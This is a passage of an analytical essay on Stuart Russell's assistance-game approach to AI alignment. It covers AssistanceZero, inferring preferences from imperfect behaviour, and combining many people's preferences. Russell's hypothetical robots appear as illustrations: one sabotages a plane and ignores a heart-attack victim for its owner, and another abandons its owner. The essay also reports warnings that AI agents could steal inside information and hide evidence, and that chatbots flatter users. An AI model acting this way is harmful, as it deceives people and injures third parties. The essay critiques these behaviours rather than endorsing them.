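2. It also predicts the person's next action, suggests promising actions for the assistant, and estimates how many points are still to come.
3. A search simulates many possible futures. In each one it picks an action for the assistant, draws an action for the person from the network's prediction, and scores the result by averaging over the possible houses.
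4. The assistant favours the actions that the search tried most often, since the search keeps returning to those that score well.
5. After each batch of games, the training program compares the network's predictions with the real blueprint and the person's real actions, and adjusts the network.

The third step uses the same averaging that Harriet's robot used for the coffee grinder. If the assistant gives a cell an 80 percent chance of being stone, placing stone there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. At 40 percent, it is worth −0.2 points, so the assistant does better to wait.

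Training the assistant takes far more games than real people could play, so the researchers needed a simulated person. They recorded five people building houses in 18 games, half played alone and half with an experienced player helping, then compared eight models of how people build. Two models assumed that people pursue the blueprint more or less optimally. These finished about 80 percent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 percent. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted individual actions much better, but their small errors accumulated and they built too slowly. The best models combined imitation with some planning. The researchers chose one that finished 26 percent in three minutes and 91 percent in twenty, compared with 95 percent in twenty for real people. Assistants trained with the near-optimal models performed worst.

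### How well it worked

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that they trained roughly the way companies train language models. One learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions to predict what the person would do next, and acted when it was confident, like a code-completion tool. The other had the same training and then learned to copy the experienced helper. All three worked with the same simulated person on 1,000 houses.

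| Assistant | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's next action | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also copies an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people then took part in a study in which each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the assistant that copied the expert, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert, in varying order. They didn't know which helper they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the copying assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one example, it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one block,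 it removed the others in that row.

This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from a person's actions. The comparison slightly favoured AssistanceZero, though, because the copying assistant had only nine recorded games of expert help to learn from, while AssistanceZero could practise for as long as its training lasted. The researchers also didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's outputs, because a single action, such as a step to the left, is hard to rate. So the study doesn't show that assistance games would work better than the usual way of training chatbots.

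We also learn little from it about preferences in Russell's sense. The researchers gave each participant a blueprint instead of letting them choose a house, so the researchers knew the right answer and could train the network on it. Nobody has such an answer for what Harriet wants from her life. If she built a real house, she would have to weigh the cost against the light, her partner's wish for a bigger kitchen, the neighbours' view, and whether she could manage the stairs at eighty. In the game, one person has one goal for one session, every block counts the same, and nothing in the blueprint is morally better or worse than anything else.

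### What the 2026 algorithms guarantee

AssistanceZero works well in tests, but its performance has no proven guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell also co-authored, proves such guarantees for a simpler game. In each of many rounds, a human learns her current preference and acts, an assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

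The benchmark is the fixed pair of strategies that would have earned the most total reward. The new algorithms guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of that total, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round over time. If the best pair averages 0.9 per round, the learners will average at least about 0.57 in the long run. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about the limits of computation is false.

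The problem is hard because there are so many strategies. Ten preferences, ten human actions and ten responses give 10^20 pairs of human and assistant strategies. Each useful response that the assistant adds to its repertoire helps less than the one before, so the algorithms can use good approximate methods for problems with that structure. The human's algorithm plans for both players and rarely changes its plan. This gives the assistant time to adapt as it tracks which response to each human action has worked well.

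For the third principle, the theorem's assumptions matter more than the 63 percent. The theorem requires the human to follow an algorithm too, which Harriet won't do. It allows her preferences to change between rounds, but not in response to the assistant's actions. It also assumes that the assistant sees the reward after every round, so the assistant can learn which responses work without inferring what she wants from her behaviour. The theorem is about how two players with a common payoff learn to coordinate, and it leaves open how a robot should infer Harriet's preferences from her behaviour when it isn't shown the reward.

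### A lost queen

Lazarski and Fisac point out that what a robot learns from one action depends on its model of how the human acts in general. Suppose Harriet is playing chess and moves a knight, which leaves her queen open to capture. Her opponent takes the queen and wins. People watching assume that she wanted to win and overlooked the threat, not that she wanted to lose. Russell makes this point in *Human Compatible* about the Go champion Lee Sedol, whose losing moves against the program AlphaGo did not show that he preferred losing.

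Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the moves themselves can't tell a robot this. They divide the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns that reward into actions. The robot sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward whatever, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward. So all of the following explanations fit Harriet's chess:

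| What Harriet wants | How she chooses her moves |
|---|---|
| To win | She looks a move or two ahead and misses some threats |
| To make exactly the moves she makes, including the one that lost the queen | Perfectly rationally |
| To avoid exactly those moves | Perfectly irrationally, always choosing what she likes least |
| Nothing | By habit |

The first explanation can also be reversed, so that Harriet wants to lose but nearly always chooses moves that work against that aim. The move that lost her queen would then be one of the few that served it.

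Each explanation calls for different help. If the first is right, the robot should warn her about the queen. If the second is right, it should leave her alone, and if the third is right, it should talk her out of every move. Watching more games wouldn't help the robot choose, because the explanations predict the same moves in every game. By Bayes's rule, a robot that starts out favouring the first explanation over its mirror image by 99 to 1 will still favour it by the same odds after a million games, so its choice between them depends on the prior its designers gave it.

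More evidence does resolve ordinary ambiguity, such as whether a fork belongs to the left of every plate. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, let the assistant set up informative situations. In their example, a person walks through a maze to a target that the assistant doesn't know, while the assistant decides which doors to unlock. It learns much more about her goal by varying the doors than by watching her in one fixed maze. But they assume that she takes the best route, or departs from it only at random. If the assistant also had to consider that she might be trying to avoid the target and navigating so badly that she reaches it anyway, no arrangement of doors would show whether she wanted to reach it or avoid it.

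When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Turning "wants to win" into its mirror image means reversing two signs, which makes the program hardly any longer. The habit explanation is even simpler, since it contains little besides the moves themselves, which every explanation has to account for. The sensible explanation must also specify which moves were mistakes and how bad they were. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the strange explanations are among the simplest, given a reasonable programming language. They argue only informally that the sensible one is more complicated, but the argument is convincing.

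They conclude that the robot needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting fairly rationally, and that it can't get these from observation alone. They see this as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

### Where a theory of error could come from

A developer could assume that people mostly do things that get them what they want. Few people would object to this, and it rules out a Harriet who always does what she likes least. That makes the theorem less alarming. The harder cases are those where two readings of her behaviour are both reasonable. Suppose Harriet sets a 6 a.m. alarm every evening so that she can go running, then switches it off every morning. She may prefer sleep, or she may prefer running but lack the willpower to get up.

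Psychology offers some help. Researchers have built models that infer people's preferences together with their bias toward the near future. Such a model could explain why Harriet keeps setting an alarm that she never obeys. But it treats her choice in the morning as the mistake because its designers decided that the pull of the near future is a bias. The details of a person's biases are also hard to specify. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A robot would have to know how strong the effect is for Harriet. People also disagree about what is rational. In a study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, participants gave different answers about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

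*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions learning the model of human behaviour from data as an alternative to writing the biases in by hand. AssistanceZero shows that this can work. Its simulated person was based on recordings of people whose blueprints the researchers had, so any block that didn't match the blueprint was an error. A robot could study Harriet's mistakes in the same way wherever her goal is known, as it is in chess. It would then have to assume that she makes similar mistakes when she chooses a job or a pension, and nobody could check that assumption.

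The most natural answer is to listen to Harriet. Russell counts speech and writing as behaviour, and after the game she will probably say that she didn't see the threat to her queen. A perfectly irrational Harriet might say the same thing, so the robot has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. Everyone makes that assumption, and it is reasonable as long as she has nothing to gain by misleading the robot. The robot could then conclude that she overlooked the threat. Listening to her helps less with the alarm, because people are not always good judges of themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of survey questions can change the values people report, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

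An assistant that asks questions also needs a model of the person who answers. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistance game in which the assistant uses ordinary language to represent what users want and can ask them to clarify. According to the paper, its model of the user must be reasonably realistic for the assistant to help actual users.

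Evidence from inside a person's head might help when behaviour doesn't reveal their goal. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a hand that only four tens can beat, and she stays in although Bob is playing very confidently. She might want the money and have calculated that he probably doesn't have the tens, or she might want to flatter him by letting him win and have read his confidence as a sign that he does. These opposite wishes lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could check whether she was calculating odds or judging Bob's confidence. With a human brain, someone would first have to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob. Using such evidence would also go beyond the third principle, which makes behaviour the ultimate source of information about human preferences.

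### How much a small mistake matters

No theory of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how much a slightly wrong one distorts the result. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between the reward a machine infers and the true one. The distance is 0 if both rank all ways of behaving in the same order and 1 if one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. At 0.5, the two rankings are almost unrelated.

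If the robot assumes that Harriet is noisily rational and misjudges only how noisy her choices are, it still infers the right ranking. But if it is even slightly wrong about how much she discounts the future or how actions change the world, the distance between the inferred and true rewards is not guaranteed to stay below 0.5. With the usual noisy models, even a tiny difference between how people actually behave and the behaviour the model predicts can leave the inferred reward close to the opposite of the true one.

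For example, suppose Harriet gives next month's rewards 90 percent of the weight of this month's, but the robot believes the figure is 89 percent. One hypothesis might be that joining a certain club gains her 89 units of utility now and loses her 100 next month. By the robot's reckoning these cancel out, since 0.89 × 100 = 89, so it expects them not to affect her behaviour and can't rule the hypothesis out. By Harriet's own weighting, joining would leave her one unit worse off, because 89 − 90 = −1. If both amounts were a thousand times larger, the robot still couldn't rule the hypothesis out, but joining would leave her 1,000 units worse off, perhaps more than everything else she cares about is worth to her.

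These are worst cases. A hidden bargain that large is implausible, and a robot that considered only plausible rewards would never infer one. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their results, provided the true reward is among those that remain. AssistanceZero illustrates how a restriction can help. It considered 10^400 goals, but each was a house in which every block was worth a point, and it was useful to real people although its model of them was only roughly right. Errors in these models still matter in practice, since the near-optimal models of people produced the worst assistants.

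Russell could also say that the robot should be as uncertain about Harriet's errors as it is about her preferences. This is a good reply and fits the second principle. A robot that gave equal weight to both readings of the alarm might let it ring once more, quietly, which would do little harm on either reading. But since both readings predict the same behaviour, watching her would never change those weights, and the robot would keep acting on the ones its designers gave it.

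### What language models know about mistakes

The theorem applies to people as well as robots, yet people judge each other's mistakes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Language models learn from writing that is full of these assumptions. Chess commentators call a lost queen a blunder, and advice columns describe people who want to go running but can't get up. A language model can therefore supply a usable theory of human error for ordinary cases, which is probably the best practical answer to the theorem.

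Laidlaw and colleagues suggest building assistance games for chatbots along these lines. One language model would play a person with a task to complete, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. But all the models might misunderstand people in the same way, in which case a high score would be weak evidence that the assistant understands them. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, the assistant's own model of the user differs from the simulated user in the tests, which is a sensible precaution, but the tests still don't involve real users.

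Writing is a kind of behaviour, but a robot can learn from it which actions were mistakes only if it trusts what the writers say, and nothing in the text can justify that trust. So the third principle needs a theory of human error that behaviour alone can't provide. This hardly matters for a lost queen in chess, because everyone agrees that losing it was a mistake. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a robot that has read both kinds of explanation still has to use one of them, or some mixture. If its sources disagree about whether Harriet's missed run was a failure or a sensible rest, it can't learn which standard to apply by reading more. It could ask Harriet to choose, but her answer in the evening may differ from her answer at six in the morning.

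## A robot that serves one owner, and one that serves everyone

Suppose a robot has learned exactly what its owner, Harriet, wants. Most of what it does for her will also affect other people, so it still has to decide how much their preferences count. The first principle refers to "human preferences" without specifying whose. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell considers two simple answers, that only the owner's preferences count and that everyone's count equally, and finds that neither works.

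### The loyal robot

In Russell's first story, Harriet has forgotten that she is due at dinner with her husband at seven for their twentieth anniversary, and she is meeting the secretary-general at half past seven. Her robot tells her not to worry, because it has delayed the secretary-general's plane with a computer malfunction. The secretary-general apologizes and will happily have lunch the next day instead.

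If Harriet were considerate, her robot would never do this, because her preferences would include other people's welfare. But if she cares nothing for strangers, her robot has no reason to leave their planes or bank accounts alone. Russell considers making her legally liable for the robot's actions, much as dog owners are liable for bites. He rejects this because it would give the robot a reason to avoid detection rather than to behave well. Even a robot that committed no crimes would push into the queue at the supermarket and walk past someone having a heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream didn't melt. Russell expects that legislators would need to pass hundreds of new laws a day to close the loopholes such robots found.

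He now sees a similar danger in existing software. According to ERR's summary of its November 2026 interview, he warned that people seeking profit could prompt AI agents to steal inside information and trade on it. So far the agents have stolen information as naively as children breaking into a bank, but he thinks they will learn to hide the evidence. The summary compares the agents to a *kratt*, a creature in Estonian folklore that steals for its master.

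The economist Robin Hanson thinks Russell exaggerates the problem. In *Russell's Human Compatible*, published on Overcoming Bias, he objects that Russell seems to imagine a world where only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone had one, he argues, the other robots would watch for cheating and coordinate to discourage it, so smart robot servants would cause no more trouble than smart human ones. This is a fair answer to the worry about thefts, and perhaps to the one about queue-jumping. It is a weaker answer to the heart attack case, since a robot that walks past the victim isn't cheating anyone. And people without robots would be protected only if somebody else's robot had a reason to care about them.

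*AI loyalty* (2020) defends loyal assistants differently. A sophisticated assistant could learn from its user's decisions how much weight she gives to other people, and act accordingly within "some hard ethical limits". This adds little to what Russell had already granted if the user is considerate. But if she is indifferent to other people, only those limits would make the assistant take them into account, and somebody else has to set them.

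### The impartial robot

In the second story, Harriet comes home very hungry after a day without lunch and asks her robot to make dinner. The robot replies that people in Somalia need help more urgently, says it is leaving now, and asks her to make her own dinner.

If everyone counts equally, the robot is right to leave Harriet and help people in Somalia, because a meal is worth far more to someone who is actually starving. Russell objects that nobody would buy such a robot, so manufacturers wouldn't build any and the people in Somalia would get nothing. He suggests that the robot could have some special loyalty to Harriet, perhaps related to the price she paid. Society might compensate her when it needed the robot elsewhere. The robots could also coordinate so that they didn't all go to Somalia at once, in which case hers might be able to stay.

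Linking loyalty to price would make the sale possible, but it would also give more weight to the preferences of people who can afford expensive robots. Hanson also points out that any extra weight on Harriet's preferences could bring the thefts back. Suppose her robot can take something from a stranger that is worth 10 to her and 15 to him. With equal weights, the theft scores 10 − 15 = −5, so the robot doesn't take it. If her preferences count double, the theft scores 20 − 15 = +5, so the robot takes it.

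The designers could add a rule against stealing. Russell approves of moral rules for machines because no machine can work out every consequence from scratch. But a robot that follows a rule only because following it usually produces better results has a reason to break it whenever it is confident that a particular theft is an exception.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

Russell takes his starting point from the economist John Harsanyi, who defended preference utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that most satisfies preferences, summed over everyone affected. Harsanyi also proved a theorem in 1955 that seems to leave no serious alternative to adding. Suppose a robot acts for two people, Ann and Ben. The theorem assumes the following:

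1. Ann and Ben each rank their options, including gambles, by expected utility.
2. The robot also ranks options by expected utility, using numbers of its own.
3. If Ann and Ben are both indifferent between two options, so is the robot.

It follows that, apart from a constant, the robot's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(robot) = w₁ × U(Ann) + w₂ × U(Ben)

The same holds for any fixed number of people, though choices that affect how many people will exist raise separate problems.

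If two options give Ann the same expected utility, and also give Ben the same, then both people are indifferent between them, and so is the robot. So the robot's ranking can depend only on Ann's and Ben's expected utilities. A coin toss between two options gives each person the average of the utilities of those options, and by the second assumption the same holds for the robot. The formula that converts Ann's and Ben's utilities into the robot's must therefore preserve averages, which means it has to be a weighted sum.

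People who reject the conclusion usually attack the second assumption. Suppose the last bus has one free seat, and Ann and Ben want it equally. A robot that adds up utilities gives the same score to handing Ann the seat and to tossing a coin for it. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer. A defender can reply that if Ann and Ben care about fairness, their utilities will already reflect it. That is true, but it means the robot is fair only to people who care about fairness.

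The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Under these assumptions alone, they could even be zero or negative. Ruling out a robot that works against both people requires a further assumption, that the robot prefers whatever everyone prefers. Harsanyi argued separately that an impersonal agent should give everyone equal weight. Few people would object to that, but equal weight has no definite meaning until someone puts Ann's and Ben's utilities on the same scale.

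### Comparing Ann with Ben

Suppose the robot can choose one of three options, A, B or C. The table shows each person's utility for each option, first as raw numbers and then after the robot rescales them so that each person's worst option is 0 and best is 1.

| Option | Ann | Ben | Raw sum | Ann, rescaled | Ben, rescaled | Rescaled sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | **10** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
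| B | 6 | 3 | 9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | **1.35** |
| C | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Option A has the higher total if we add Ann's and Ben's raw scores, but B does if we rescale the scores first. Both methods give Ann and Ben equal weight and are consistent with every choice either of them would make. Ann's score of 6 for B means that she is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of A and a 40 percent chance of C. Assuming her preferences fit on a single scale at all, we can learn that proportion from her choices, but not how large her units are compared with Ben's.

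Suppose one of Ben's units is worth k of Ann's. The totals are then 10 for A, 6 + 3k for B and 4k for C. A is best if k is below 4/3, B if k is between 4/3 and 6, and C if k is above 6. So each of the three options best realizes human preferences at some value of k.

Russell presents this problem fairly. He quotes the economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote in 1871 that between minds "no common denominator of feeling is possible", and Kenneth Arrow, who held that such comparisons have no meaning. He is much less pessimistic than either, and suggests several ways to compare people:

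- Assume that everyone has the same scale, for instance with immediate death at 0 and a maximally happy life at 1.
- Measure people's brains. If two people react to a lollipop with the same smiles and the same dopamine, he thinks it odd to insist that one enjoys it a thousand times more.
- Use time as a common currency, and compare lollipops and pinpricks with five extra minutes in an airport departure lounge.

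The remark about lollipops seems right, and it should reassure anyone who fears that other people's feelings are wholly unknowable. But preferences in Russell's sense include preferences about what happens to the oceans in two hundred years, and satisfying those may produce no pleasure for a scanner to measure. Using time as the measure has a different weakness, because five minutes matter more to a parent who is late to collect a child than to someone with a good novel. A robot that counts everyone's minutes equally is therefore assuming the comparison between people that it was meant to work out.

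A common scale also needs fixed end points. If the end points are the best and worst options available, as in the table, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the robot's decision. Suppose a fourth option, D, is worth 0 to Ann and −12 to Ben. Ben's scale now extends down to −12, which shrinks the differences between his other options. The totals become 1.75 for A, about 1.54 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D, so the robot switches from B to A. Using death and the happiest possible life as end points avoids this, since they don't depend on which options are available, though someone still has to decide that those end points should count the same for everyone.

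Russell also suggests that the robot could start with a broad prior over people's scales, which he expects to differ but not usually by very large factors. This seems a natural extension of the second principle, but it can make the robot's choice depend on whose units it uses, even when its beliefs stay the same. Suppose the robot thinks k is equally likely to be 1/4 or 4. On average, one of Ben's units is then worth 2.125 of Ann's, which gives totals of 10 for A, about 12.4 for B and 8.5 for C, so the robot chooses B. But one of Ann's units is also worth 2.125 of Ben's on average. If the robot calculates in Ben's units, A gets 21.25, B gets 15.75 and C gets 4, so it chooses A.

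The economist Amartya Sen proposed a more modest approach in 1970, which he called partial comparability. We can judge without an exact scale that the Romans lost more than Nero gained when Rome burned. A robot that is confident k lies somewhere between 2 and 5 can likewise choose B. If it is confident only that k lies between 1/2 and 3, it can rule out C but has to leave the choice between A and B open. This is probably the best approach for a cautious robot, though somebody still has to decide which values of k are reasonable. It would settle many of the cases that matter most, such as whether to delay a plane full of people for one dinner.

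### When the scale isn't the problem

Even perfect comparisons of people's utilities wouldn't satisfy everyone. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a person whose pleasures and pains are many times more intense than anyone else's. A robot that maximized the sum of utilities would keep taking things from other people to give to him. Russell rejects the reply that no such people exist, because humans already treat themselves as utility monsters in relation to rats. Measuring everyone's utility on a scale from 0 to 1 would remove the monster's advantage, but if his pain really is a thousand times worse than other people's, the robot would ignore nearly all of it.

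Sen raised the opposite case, of a person who gets less out of resources than others do. Suppose that people's utility grows with the square root of their money, and that a disability halves the utility one woman gets from hers. If a robot divides a sum between her and someone without the disability so as to maximize total utility, she receives a fifth of it. Even an equal share would have left her worse off than the other person, and the robot's division widens the gap. Better measurement would not change this result, because the robot has already measured both people's utility correctly.

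Adding up people's utilities also disadvantages those who are kind. Russell divides a person's utility into their own well-being and a "caring factor" multiplied by the well-being of others. Suppose Ann is selfish, while Ben cares about Ann's well-being half as much as his own. The robot has 13 cakes, and each person's well-being is the square root of the number of cakes they get. Ann's well-being counts fully in her own utility and by half in Ben's, so the robot maximizes 1.5 times her well-being plus his. It therefore gives Ann nine cakes and Ben four.

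Russell admits that this may look grossly unfair. He replies that Ben can be happier overall, which is true here, since Ben's utility is 3.5 and Ann's is 3. He adds that Ben would resist any transfer of resources from Ann to himself. This is wrong in the example, since taking a fifth cake from Ann would raise Ben's utility from 3.5 to about 3.65. It is also wrong whenever the other person is selfish and the robot could shift resources either way. At the division with the highest total utility, a small transfer must raise one person's utility by as much as it lowers the other's. Selfish Ann loses by giving something up, so Ben must gain. He therefore has grounds to complain, and he is in this position only because he is nicer than she is.

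The robot could avoid this by counting only people's preferences about their own welfare. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls these welfare preferences and considers them the ones to which Harsanyi's theorem most intuitively applies. Ann and Ben would then get equal shares. But this would mean giving up Russell's broad definition, under which Ben's concern for Ann is as much a preference as his taste for cake. Harsanyi himself excluded preferences for harming others, which raises other problems.

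### When people believe different things

Russell points out that Harsanyi's theorem also depends on the unstated assumption that everyone has the same beliefs about the world. Andrew Critch and Russell studied what happens without this assumption in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), and *Human Compatible* explains the result with an example about a day out. Ann wants to go to the cinema and Ben wants to go to the beach. Suppose Ann is 90 percent sure of rain and Ben is 90 percent sure of sunshine. The robot proposes the cinema if it rains and the beach if it doesn't. Each is 90 percent sure of getting their way, so both prefer this plan to tossing a coin.

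Then it rains, and they go to the cinema. The robot had multiplied each person's utility if it rained by the probability that person gave to rain, 0.9 for Ann and 0.1 for Ben. If their weights started equal, Ann's is now nine times Ben's. If the plan covers a second day with the same disagreement and it rains again, Ann's weight becomes 81 times Ben's. In general, people's weights change in proportion to how well their beliefs predicted what happened.

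Russell calls the formula "inegalitarian-sounding" but familiar to any parent. It is harmless for an afternoon out, but over a lifetime it would take away nearly all the influence of anyone who started out badly misinformed, perhaps through no fault of their own. Ann and Ben also accepted the plan only because each expected the other to be wrong. The robot could instead keep their weights equal and use its own weather forecast, but it would then sometimes reject a plan that everyone prefers. Choosing between these policies requires a view about what the robot owes people who are mistaken.

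### Reasons to mislead the robot

So far the robot has known what Ann and Ben want, but it has to learn this from them. In the paperclip game, the person gave up two cents to teach the robot because they shared a goal. Ann and Ben want different things, so they may have a reason to deceive the robot. Suppose it adds up whatever raw numbers they report. Ben can claim that B is worth 5 to him instead of 3, which raises B's total from 9 to 11. The robot then chooses B instead of A, and Ben gets 3 instead of 0. Ann's best response is to exaggerate too.

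A fixed scale limits this but doesn't prevent it. Suppose B were worth only 2 to Ann, so that the rescaled totals were 1 for A, 0.95 for B and 1 for C. If Ben is honest, A and C tie, and a coin toss between them is worth 2 to him on average. If he pretends to like B as much as C, B's total rises to 1.2, so B wins and he gets 3.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), which Russell co-wrote, analyzes this problem by building on a theorem about voting that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. A procedure is straightforward if everyone has a way of acting that is best for them whatever the others do. Voting for one candidate isn't straightforward when there are three, because someone whose favourite can't win does better by voting for their second choice. Gibbard proved that every straightforward procedure without an element of chance either allows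 only two possible outcomes or lets one person decide.

A robot that watches people and then acts for them is also such a procedure, with demonstrations in place of ballots. Fickinger and colleagues show that Gibbard's result applies whenever people care little enough about the demonstrations compared with what the robot does afterwards. They also ran a small simulation in which two people each demonstrate a route and the robot infers one reward from both, using a common form of inverse reinforcement learning. The second person did best by demonstrating honestly when their tastes overlapped, but by giving a misleading demonstration when their tastes had nothing in common.

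If the robot tosses a coin to decide whether Ann or Ben gets to choose, neither has any reason to lie. With the utilities in the table, Ann will choose A and Ben will choose C, so on average Ann gets 5 and Ben gets 2. Both would have preferred the compromise, B, which gives Ann 6 and Ben 3. We can conclude this without comparing Ann's utilities with Ben's.

Fickinger and colleagues look for a solution in what they call a bandit game, named after slot machines. People take turns pulling one of several arms, each of which gives each person a fixed reward which that person knows. The robot sees which arms people pull but not their rewards, then pulls an arm itself, aiming for the highest average reward across everyone. If there is only one person and she is perfectly rational, the robot can just copy her, but with two such people it may never find the best arm. If Ann likes arm A best and Ben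 likes arm C best, they will always pull those arms, and the robot won't discover that both like arm B well enough to give it the highest average reward. If the robot then settles on A or C, the average reward will be a little lower than it could have been on every pull, however long the game lasts.

Because people receive the rewards of the arms they pull, they have a reason not to lie. The paper assumes that each person's rewards add up to 1, which makes C worth 4/7 to Ben and B worth 3/7. Each time he pulls the wrong arm, he loses at least 1/7. If the robot will act only once, he can gain at most 4/7 by misleading it, so he never benefits from lying more than four times. Suppose everyone pulls nine times, and the robot goes by the arm each person pulled most often. Ben would have to lie at least five times to disguise his favourite, so he has nothing to gain by lying.

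This reveals only people's favourites. To find compromises, the robot needs their whole ranking, so the paper proposes a second procedure. The robot picks a person and carries out her choice only if she hasn't chosen that arm before, which leads her to work down her list. Now and then it also pulls an arm at random. Fickinger and colleagues prove that people then do best by revealing their true order of preference. They also prove that, even in the worst case, the best possible total is larger than the robot's by a factor that grows no faster than √(M log M), where M is the number of arms. Apart from a constant multiplier, that comes to about 5 for ten arms and 83 for a thousand. The guarantee therefore weakens as the options multiply, and a machine choosing among whole futures would have a great many.

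According to the paper, its methods apply to fairly simple problems, and preventing manipulation in general remains an open problem. One difficulty is that people are honest in the game because their own pulls matter a lot compared with the robot's. A household robot would reverse the proportions, watching Harriet for a month and then acting for her for years. Economists have other mechanisms that make people honest by charging them for the effect their reports have on everyone else. These mechanisms compare wishes in money, so a wish counts for more if the person can afford to pay for it. The bandit game has no such charges, but it fixes in advance how Ann's wishes compare with Ben's by requiring each person's rewards to add up to 1.

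### Who chooses the rule

Russell thinks critics make too much of human disagreement. In his reply to Gardels, he argued that a machine maximizing the sum of everyone's utilities would automatically respect plural values. Its choices would reflect the supposed communitarian values of Chinese people when only they were affected, and the supposed individualism of Americans when only they were.

This works for actions that affect only one group, but few do, since preferences in Russell's sense cover whole futures. An American may care a great deal about how people live in China, and the sum has to count that too. People also have convictions about how decisions should be made. Suppose a village believes that nobody should ever overrule a family about a burial. The machine counts how much the villagers would mind and overrules the family if enough other people would gain. In the notes to *Human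 Compatible*, Russell says a merit of his approach is that it accommodates people who hold different moral theories without insisting that any of them is correct. But the machine would still act on the sum, and these theories disagree about whether it should.

Russell told ERR in November 2026 that a machine short of knowledge should go by the interests of all humanity, not just those of its user. This advice leaves the same question open. Daily Baltic reports it alongside his complaint that chatbots learn to please their users even when the pleasing answer is false, and it makes sense as a remedy for flattery. But a machine with too little information about one user has even less about everyone, and it also needs a rule for combining their interests. If Harriet's robot weighted everyone's interests equally, it would leave her to help people in greater need in Somalia.

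Some researchers think developers should take such rules from social choice theory, the study of how to combine the preferences of a group's members. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use the theory to decide who gives feedback, what kind they give, and how to combine it. Companies already face these questions when they train language models on human ratings. If the raters disagree, a single scoring function trained on their judgments still combines them in some way, even if nobody at the company has considered how. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys research that tests such methods against axioms, which are conditions any reasonable rule should meet, and identifies circumstances in which the methods provably fail. An axiom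 can expose failures like the switch from B to A when option D appeared.

Axioms are more useful for ruling out bad ways to combine people's preferences than for choosing a good one. Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings meets even a short list of plausible conditions. Developers therefore have to choose which condition to give up, or choose a way to compare how much outcomes matter to different people.

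The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works on AI ethics, argues that the task is to find fair principles for machines that people can accept despite their lasting differences in values. The 2026 survey describes alignment in much the same way. Fair principles needn't involve adding up people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests, for instance, that developers might give more say to the people a system could harm most directly. It also considers a copyright veto, which might be a policy everyone would prefer once they understood its costs and benefits. Russell's remark that the right to life trumps a religious belief every time fits this approach better than it fits adding up preferences, because people could agree to it without first measuring how strongly the believers feel.

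The robot should ask people how they want it to combine their preferences, and the answers might rule out a great deal, but they may also conflict. Ann does best if the robot adds up raw numbers, and Ben does better if it rescales them. If each of them asks for the rule that suits them, the robot needs another rule to combine their answers. Somebody has to end this regress by adopting a rule, whether a legislature, a company or the people concerned voting under a procedure they already accept. Until then, a machine told to maximize the realization of human preferences has no single quantity to maximize, because A, B and C each come out best under some way of adding up Ann's and Ben's preferences.

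## Cruel, envious and prejudiced preferences

Even an agreed way of adding up preferences can favour something terrible. The philosopher John Tasioulas (2022) makes this point against Russell in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*. He imagines a large crowd of bloodthirsty spectators in ancient Rome who want to see lions eat a few Christians, and asks why this should not go ahead if the right act is whichever one satisfies preferences most.

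Suppose one Christian would lose 1,000,000 units of utility by being killed, and 50,000 spectators would each gain 30 by watching. The spectators would gain 1,500,000 in total, which is 500,000 more than the Christian would lose. At these rates, a machine that maximized total utility would hold the show whenever it expected more than 33,333 spectators.

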